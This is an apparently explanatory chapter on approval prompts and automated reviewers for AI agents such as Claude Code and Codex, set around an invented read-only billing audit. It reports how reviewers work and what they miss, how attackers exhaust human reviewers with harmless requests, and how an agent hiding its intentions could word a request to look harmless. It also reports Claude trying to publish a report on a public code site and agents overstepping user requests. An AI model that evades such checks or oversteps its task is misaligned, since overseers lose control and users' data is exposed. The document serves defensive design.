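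*Stop asking me* (2026) shows how a careful user can end up with a broad rule. In it, an engineer describes writing more than 80 narrow permission patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting their punctuation. The engineer still got permission prompts for compound commands, such as one that changed to a repository's folder, fetched the latest history and listed five entries, and eventually gave up and replaced the patterns with one broad allowance.

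The prompts may have been justified, though the engineer saw them as interrupting a harmless lookup. Claude Code requires approval when a command changes folder and then runs the version-control program git, because git can execute scripts stored in the new folder. A team can reduce the number of prompts by giving the agent dedicated tools for common searches, so that it rarely needs a compound shell command.

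Accumulated rules are easy to find with Claude Code's /permissions command, which lists every rule and the file it came from. Before the billing audit, the team should save that list with the action log and remove any rule it cannot explain. Administrators can also disable bypass mode for the organisation.

### The change of August 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code asked the user before every file write and shell command. Anthropic called this "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated reviewer decides on most actions that would previously have prompted the user. Users who had set a different default kept it. Anthropic later extended the change to interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the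 US health-privacy law.

Anthropic argued that the prompts no longer worked well as a check, since users approved 97% of them. That approval rate is weak evidence on its own because, as the company acknowledges, most requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also cited a trial with 1,053 testers in which the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because a model graded the sessions and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

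Anthropic kept a reservation. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The change affects inspection mainly through shell commands, because Claude Code already allowed most file reads without a prompt. Where auto mode is available, the automated reviewer now decides by default whether to allow shell commands in plan mode. More importantly, Anthropic says Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks if a user starts a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, which leaves only the instruction not to edit.

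### Whether "cautious" still means asking a person

Requiring approval is cautious only if the person who answers makes a decision. When people approve requests out of habit, the setting only delays the agent briefly. Microsoft objects that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Microsoft and Anthropic both sell agents that are more valuable when they interrupt less, so they have an interest in finding fault with frequent approval requests. Anthropic's figures on broad rules and bypassed checks still support the criticism, since many users had already stopped the prompts themselves.

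Fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer, but Anthropic's targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. It doesn't check most file reads, so it is poorly suited to judging whether an agent should have opened a file of customer records.

For an inspecting agent, refusal is usually the more cautious default, because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It also interferes less with the agent's task than it would for a coding agent, which has to change files. In the billing audit, the harness can refuse every write and every unlisted tool without asking anyone. A person then decides only on requests that would widen the audit, such as access to another database table, and these should be few enough to read carefully.

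## Choosing what a person must approve

If the harness automatically blocks writes and unlisted tools, people have few decisions to make during an inspection. Four are worth reserving for them: whether the plan is sound, whether the agent may read sensitive material, whether data may leave the team's systems, and whether a finding is good enough to act on. An automated reviewer can handle some of the other requests.

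### Four places for a gate

Most general advice on approval gates assumes an agent that changes things. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and a person decides whatever is left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts read operations in the group that needs no approval, which is too permissive for an inspecting agent. When the agent reads a customer's record, the harness sends it to the model provider and nobody can take it back, so the read belongs with deletions and payments when actions are sorted by reversibility.

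A person should first approve the agent's plan, which should state the question the audit is meant to answer, what the agent will read and skip, the tools it will use, and the caps on time and volume. An engineer who knows the billing service should review the plan, because its most likely fault is an omission, such as the folder that calculates refunds. If the engineer rejects the plan, the agent revises and resubmits it, which takes a few minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do read them.

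Approving a plan can grant more than the reviewer intended. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's plan mode prepares changes, so when the user approves a plan, Claude leaves the mode and starts editing. If the user started the session with permission bypass enabled, the approval option turns the bypass on. Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, approves the plan while the approval prompt is open. A team that wants only an inspection can keep the plan in an ordinary document.

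Before a sensitive read, the reviewer needs to see the exact file, table or query, the kind of data in it, roughly how many records the agent will read, and why it needs them. The request should also mention any less revealing data that could serve the same purpose. For example, if the agent suspects that the service charges some invoices twice, a count of duplicates may be enough to check this without exposing any customer's name.

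The person responsible for the data should decide, because the engineer running the audit mainly wants it finished. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's access decisions often contradicted their own beliefs, especially under time pressure. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data an AI assistant could share, and participants often allowed too much or too little. The researchers' model predicted these choices with 85.1% accuracy, but predicting them correctly includes reproducing the participants' mistakes.

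If a person refuses access to data, the agent continues without it and the report lists the gap. The refusal has to cover the data, not just one route to it, since an address in a closed table may also appear in a log. The reviewer should also check how far an approval extends. When Claude Code first asks to read outside the working folder, it offers two "yes" options. One allows only that read, and the other allows all such reads from then on without asking again.

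Before the agent sends data out, the reviewer should see the full text, the destination and who can read it there. A summary is not enough, because exposing a single password in a quoted log line can cause harm. Somebody who knows both the data and the recipients, such as the security lead, should make the decision. This approval cannot cover the text sent to the model provider with every call, so the team has to decide whether to allow that when it gives the agent access to the material.

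If a request to send data is refused, the data should stay where it is until a person removes the sensitive details or chooses another destination. The agent should not look for another route itself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

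A person approves the findings after the agent has finished its calls, so the approval doesn't delay the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this pattern post-execution review. For each finding, the reviewer needs the claim, the relevant lines of the fixed version, the reasoning that connects them, and a check that could prove the claim wrong. In the AWS inventory case, that check was whether the -v1 table existed.

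An engineer who maintains the code is best placed to judge a finding, and needs to be able to answer "I can't tell" as well as confirm or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six choices in designing an approval request, including its scope, the information shown and the available answers. A rejected finding stays on record with the reason, so that nobody investigates it twice. An undecided finding goes to a second engineer and does not become a ticket in the meantime.

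An approval gate works only if a refusal blocks the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts such a gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible. The billing agent has no credentials for the ticket system, so it cannot file a finding that the engineer rejected. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which covers software release pipelines, says that only authorised people should be able to remove or bypass a gate, and that deadline pressure can lead people to approve actions without properly reviewing them.

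Sources disagree on whether to keep requiring approval for actions that people always approve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests considering automatic approval for such actions. Jarmak would expand an agent's authority one class of action at a time, but would always require approval for some actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that always requires confirmation before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. Always requiring approval for some actions is safer, because a reviewer who approves every request may have stopped reading the requests.

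Teams may have to build some permission controls themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Why more requests can mean less safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how an approval gate performs when its reviewer gets tired. The model uses 125 example actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

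A language model then played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded, who labelled the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree less or more, but a team can reduce disagreement by writing down what counts as sensitive before the audit starts.

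In the fatigue part of the model, a reviewer judges perfectly up to some number of requests, called the capacity. Each request beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 70% at the 40th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

A guard, which is a program that scores each action for risk, decides which ones to send to this reviewer. If it sends too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan varied the share sent and looked for the safest setting:

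| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan acknowledges that safety peaks below full review because the model assumes reviewers tire, and nobody fitted the rate of decline to real reviewers. A decline in reviewers' performance is plausible, since paid testers in Anthropic's trial stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

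The 64% should not serve as a target either. Turan labelled two-thirds of his examples dangerous, so a high rate of approval requests suited them. In a read-only audit, nearly every call is a harmless file read, so a much lower rate would be appropriate. Misses also remained common at the best setting, partly because the guard judged these hard cases poorly.

Attackers can also exploit fatigue by using harmless requests to tire the reviewer before sending a harmful one. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent only 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh until about 100 harmless actions.

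Real sessions can produce this many requests. *Aegis OS* (2026) applied a typical list of permitted folders and commands to records of real coding sessions, and 28.54% of tool calls still required an approval prompt. At that rate, the billing audit's 600 calls would produce 171 prompts. Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach the 20% floor with more than 100 prompts still to answer.

*Aegis OS* also describes a modelled run in which the agent worked in a private copy and asked for approval once per task, when it wanted to commit the result. This cut approval prompts by 94%, to 50 for 1,500 calls. The same arrangement suits an agent that inspects software, because most of its calls leave nothing to undo and people can concentrate on the findings at the end.

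### How an automated reviewer decides

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents how the automated reviewer in Codex handles a request:

1. The agent works inside its sandbox. Calls that the sandbox permits run without review.
2. When a call would cross the boundary, for example to reach a blocked network address, the harness holds it and sends the request to a second Codex agent.
3. The second agent reads a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, together with the exact action proposed. It does not see the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks of its own but rarely does.
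4. It approves or denies the action and gives a reason. Approved actions run.
5. After a denial, the harness passes the reason to the first agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.
6. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, the harness ends the agent's current turn.

A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and may still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

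Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different design, in which Claude Code's harness first applies the user's rules and lets read-only actions through. Most other actions go to a two-stage reviewer. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the outputs because they may contain injected instructions. A separate check scans the outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. But without the outputs, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found an identifier in a real query result or made it up.

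Anthropic notes that the reviewer also doesn't see read-only lookups, such as file reads and searches. This is a larger gap for inspection work. If the agent reads a customer file and later sends a message, the reviewer may see the message but not the source of its contents. Customers can list sensitive locations for the reviewer to protect, but a deny rule gives firmer protection because ordinary file reads never reach the reviewer.

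When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the harness denies the action.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted people under manual approval, but went to an automated reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

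At those ratios, the billing audit's 600 calls would produce about 43 reviews and probably no questions for a person. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox. The snapshot also does not show how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have denied.

### What automated reviewers miss

Separate tests measure what these reviewers miss. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for their own reviewers, and Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack its reviewer. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested Claude Code's reviewer on tasks with a clear purpose but an unclear scope or level of risk.

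| Reviewer | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
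| Claude Code | Dangerous actions under deliberately unclear instructions | 81.0% |

The last figure is consistent with the others because the tasks were different. More than a third of the actions in that test never reached the reviewer, since Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without review. A read-only sandbox prevents those edits. But even among the actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

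In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own tests, the reviewer had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said, such as a general request to clean up, as permission. Unclear instructions make this mistake more likely. The billing team should therefore state the audit's limits in its own message to the agent, because Claude Code's reviewer can read that message but not the agent's explanations.

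Anthropic also accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. An inspecting agent can usually work around a wrong block, so a team building its own reviewer would do better to stay close to the stricter first-stage setting.

The Codex figures depend on what counts as dangerous. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering in the injection test, the share of cases missed rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They explain that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They also warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving some commands, and an agent that hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless.

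### Gates for the billing audit

The table divides the 600 calls in the invented audit, with access limited as described earlier.

| What the agent tries to do | Calls | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search the source code | 470 | Nobody; the call runs | The agent has a fixed copy without write access |
| Read the configuration and exported logs | 80 | Nobody; the call runs | A script has already removed passwords and customers' details |
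| Query table structure and row counts | 20 | Nobody; the call runs within the caps | The database account cannot read customers' rows |
| Run a shell command that the harness cannot classify | 22 | Automated reviewer | The sandbox limits the harm from a wrong approval |
| Write, use an unlisted tool or contact an outside network | 5 | Nobody; the harness refuses | The audit never needs these |
| Open another log folder or database table | 3 | The person who answers for the data | The request widens the audit |

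The cautious default treats an unclassifiable command as a write and refuses it, but the automated reviewer can allow the 22 commands. A reviewer like Claude Code's fits this role, while Codex's needs further configuration because it examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. If routine requests keep reaching the reviewer, the team should follow OpenAI's advice and adjust the boundary with narrow rules.

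People make 45 decisions: one on the plan, three on requests for wider access, one on sending the report outside the team, and 40 on the findings. Only the access requests can arise during the run. If they come at night, the harness refuses and records them, and the data's owner can decide in the morning whether a second run is worthwhile.

A person reviews all 40 findings before they become tickets because no earlier step checks whether they are true. An automated reviewer checks whether an action is safe, and filing a ticket is safe even if the ticket is wrong. But someone acting on a wrong ticket may change working code. Unreviewed tickets also leave the work of checking to the people who maintain the service, as curl's maintainers found.

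Checking only a sample would save time but would be too likely to miss false findings. If four of the 40 findings are false and an engineer checks ten at random, there is a 30% chance that the sample contains none of the four. Checking all 40 at ten minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If two engineers split the work, each would review 20 findings, which is below a capacity of 25 requests. That capacity comes from Turan's assumptions, so the team would have to determine its own.

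## How often people stop a harmful action at an approval prompt

In three trials published between August and November 2026, the share of harmful requests that people stopped at an approval prompt ranged from 14% to 76%. The trials differed in who answered the prompt, how rare the harmful requests were and what the prompt displayed. All three involved agents that could make changes, so a team whose agent only inspects software has to work out which results apply.

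### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

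The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
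|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this trial, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A person who sees only a few requests might do better than a tester answering dozens, but the trial did not test this.

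Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Tiredness may explain the fall, but it cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start. Turan's model of reviewer fatigue assumes perfect judgement at the outset, which is far better than these testers managed.

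Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who rush through the prompts reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Showing the dangerous command at a random point would largely rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report how the organisers chose when to show it, or how many testers were in the late group.

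### How far the result carries

The testers were not working in their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, which probably lowered their catch rate. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have raised it, and so should the plainly dangerous commands, since a harmful request in real work often looks routine. It isn't clear which effects were stronger, so a team should not assume that its own engineers would have the same 13.6% catch rate.

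The finding that the automated reviewer stopped more commands than people did is more reliable than the exact percentages. Chance would move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way. Engineers working in their own code would have to stop six and a half times as many commands as the testers did to match the automated reviewer.

That ranking applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. Other requests are harmful only because they exceed the instructions, and the person who wrote the instructions has an advantage in judging these because they know what the instructions were meant to cover. The automated reviewer does worse on such requests, and it missed 17% of real oversteps. When Anthropic published that figure in March 2026, it said that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August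 trial suggests that few people are that careful, but a team may have some who are.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. The catch rate means little without that figure, because a person who refused every prompt would stop every harmful action but also keep the agent from doing its work.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the automated reviewer and reported the trial in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. It did not name the research vendor or list the commands, so outsiders cannot check whether they were the kind that its reviewer handles best. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the automated reviewer is the better choice. But he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent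 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a rate Anthropic had put at 93% in March. This seems consistent with the trial's results, but the rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts. If 5 in every 1,000 prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves 99.5%, which is more than Claude Code users approve.

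The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have an opinion. But rejecting a plan mostly requires judging the work, whereas refusing a command requires judging danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. For 65%, one reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show that the same people would notice a dangerous item in one.

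Rising approval can also reflect earned trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to separate trust from habit in reviews of code written by agents. Over time, reviewers approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments, and these changes tended to occur together. The paper argues that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. It concedes that reviewers may reasonably make somewhat less effort when an agent has done well.

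Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier analysis by Anthropic found that new Claude Code users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupted more often, at about 9% of work steps, up from about 5%. Anthropic took this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise edits, which a developer can undo, but it works less well for an inspecting agent, because the harness may already have sent a customer's record to the model provider before anyone interrupts.

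### The comparison of flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic counted harm as serious from a score of 7, but manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every threshold it tested.

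The comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety system flags auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, serious cases make up a smaller share of those flagged sessions even when they are just as common overall. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

In a "manually approved" session, the user may also never have seen the harmful command. Many users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some time bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap could come from commands that never produced a prompt in manual mode. The comparison is useful for choosing a default because it covers manual approval as people actually set it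 up, but it does not measure how well they answer prompts.

### Yan's trial with everyday tasks

Yan ran a trial with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 overreached, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Examples of overreach were buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

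Participants worked under one of three permission designs. In the first, 34 people decided on every action. In the second, used by 44 people, a language model let 8 actions run and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. In the third, 35 people wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

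| Overreaching action | Approved when people decided on everything | Approved when a model screened first | Approved when people's own rules said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
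| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones and refused only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They took roughly eight seconds per decision. Most people seem to have regarded one of the overreaching actions, the call to the airport, as helpful. Excluding that call, they stopped 68% of the other six.

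The rules written in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan could not establish why. Some of the difference is due to selection, since people who felt strongly about private data could choose "never" and so saw no prompt for it. Selection does not explain all of it, because the assistant still read private messages for 54% of the people who wrote rules (19 of 35, a total that includes the 10 who chose "never" and the 2 who chose "allow"), compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action.

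This group was not fully randomized, because Yan recruited extra people into it after the initial random assignment. The result was similar among the 94 participants who joined before then. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers' overall protection was reliably weaker than that of people who decided on everything, but not reliably weaker than that of people in the design with model screening.

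The private-data category is the most relevant to a team that writes rules for an inspecting agent. No task in the simulated day required private data, so choosing "never" would have blocked both intrusive reads without disrupting any task, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". In 24 of 56 cases where participants had answered "never" to a matching question before the trial, they approved the action when prompted. Participants in all three designs reported a similarly strong sense of control, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control would not have revealed the weaker protection.

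### Why the catch rates differ so much

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of harmful requests, while the participants in Yan's trial who decided on every action stopped 59.7%. Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers in the middle of a coding task. Yan's participants had also answered eight questions beforehand that made them think about which actions an assistant should take without asking. Software knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since it should have favoured Anthropic's testers.

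Harmful requests were also much rarer in Anthropic's trial, at one per session compared with 7 in 18. Studies of people searching images for rare targets suggest that this matters a great deal. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in 2% of trials than in 50%. People who rarely see a target become quicker to answer that nothing is there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

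Reading a command differs from searching an X-ray, and Yan's data don't support the explanation. Overreaching actions made up 39% of the prompts for people who decided on everything and 70% for people with model screening, yet the second group approved slightly more of them. However, both shares are far higher than in real work, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when harmful requests are rare.

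Yan's prompts also named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, whereas a coding agent's prompt is often a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of 290 user reports about agents and files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Willison describes a similar case in which a malicious software package tells the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command is the attack, but the person approving it can't tell that from its text.

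*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that varied the content of the approval prompt. The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. Many of the malicious requests looked harmless when read alone. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person can recognise the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

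| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and its inputs as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

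Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long and felt more demanding, which a reviewer could manage for a few requests but hardly for hundreds. No version worked well for every attack. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the two fullest prompts.

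Hossain and colleagues caution that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently from volunteers who see one in half of all requests. None of the three trials varied rarity, prompt content and distraction separately in the same setting, so it is still unknown how much each contributes to the gap between 14% and 76%. A team's own rate will probably be nearer the low end if its reviewers are busy, the prompts consist of commands and harmful requests are rare.

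### What developers report about their own habits

Wu and colleagues found no clear sign that developers who review code carefully also check agent actions more closely. They asked their 203 developers how they review code and how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the others was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

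Reading code and approving actions appear to be separate habits. Developers review code after the changes are made and can return to the list of changes, whereas at a prompt they have to predict what an action will do in the middle of other work. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets and personal data.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. A warning or a training session may therefore not change what people do at the prompt, though the finding doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

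These figures describe habits, which Wu and colleagues avoid calling mistakes. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be reasonable. The developers also answered from memory, and they were not asked which actions they had already permitted through standing rules.

People may also overrate their own attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. But when asked how they handled requests, only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that tool makers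 should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Requests to read probably get less scrutiny than requests to write. In the same survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Those habits make sense for a coding agent, but an inspecting agent's most important requests are themselves reads, such as opening a table of customers' addresses. The words "read-only" on the prompt could reassure the reviewer just when close review matters most. Developers do treat some reads with more care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% often approved reading secrets and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any action in the survey.

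### The effect of asking less often

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 approval prompts, 5 of them for harmful actions. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were late in their sessions would stop 5% of harmful actions, or an average of 0.25 per 1,000 prompts (5 × 0.05). In 77% of such runs, the reviewer would stop none of the 5.

Now suppose the harness shows the reviewer only the 50 riskiest requests and lets the others run. If those 50 include 4 of the 5 harmful ones and the reviewer stops 17% of the harmful requests shown, the expected number stopped is 4 × 0.17 = 0.68. On average, the reviewer stops nearly three times as many harmful actions while answering a twentieth of the prompts.

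That gain depends on which 50 requests the reviewer sees. A random 50 would contain 0.25 harmful requests on average, and the reviewer would stop about 0.04. At these catch rates, asking less often is safer than asking every time only if the 50 prompts contain at least 1.5 harmful requests on average.

Even with a good selection, more than four of the five harmful actions go through. The harness can prevent far more of them by refusing some requests outright. Suppose four of the five harmful requests are attempts to write or to use an unlisted tool, and the fifth is one of five requests to read sensitive data.

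| Arrangement | Prompts | Stopped by the harness | Stopped by the person | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Ask about the 50 riskiest requests and allow the rest | 50 | 0 | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Refuse writes and unlisted tools, and ask about five sensitive reads | 5 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

An inspecting agent can work under the last arrangement because it never needs to write. This is the main reason to expect approval prompts to work better for inspection than Anthropic's figures suggest. In the billing audit, only three requests for wider access reach a person during the run, so no reviewer gets to a fiftieth prompt. The expectation that prompts will work better is inferred from trials of other kinds of agent. No trial has yet compared few prompts with many for an agent that only reads. The 17% also comes from plainly dangerous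 commands, whereas a request to open one more table looks mild.

With only three prompts, the team can make each one as detailed as the best version in the trial by Hossain and colleagues. For a request to open the customer table, the prompt would include the limit from the approved plan ("no customers' personal details"), the exact table and columns, and a warning that approval would send 40,000 names and addresses to the model provider. At one minute per request, review would take three minutes over the whole audit. If the plan already rules out such data, the team should set the rule to "never" instead of using a prompt.

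## Keeping a log of what the agent did

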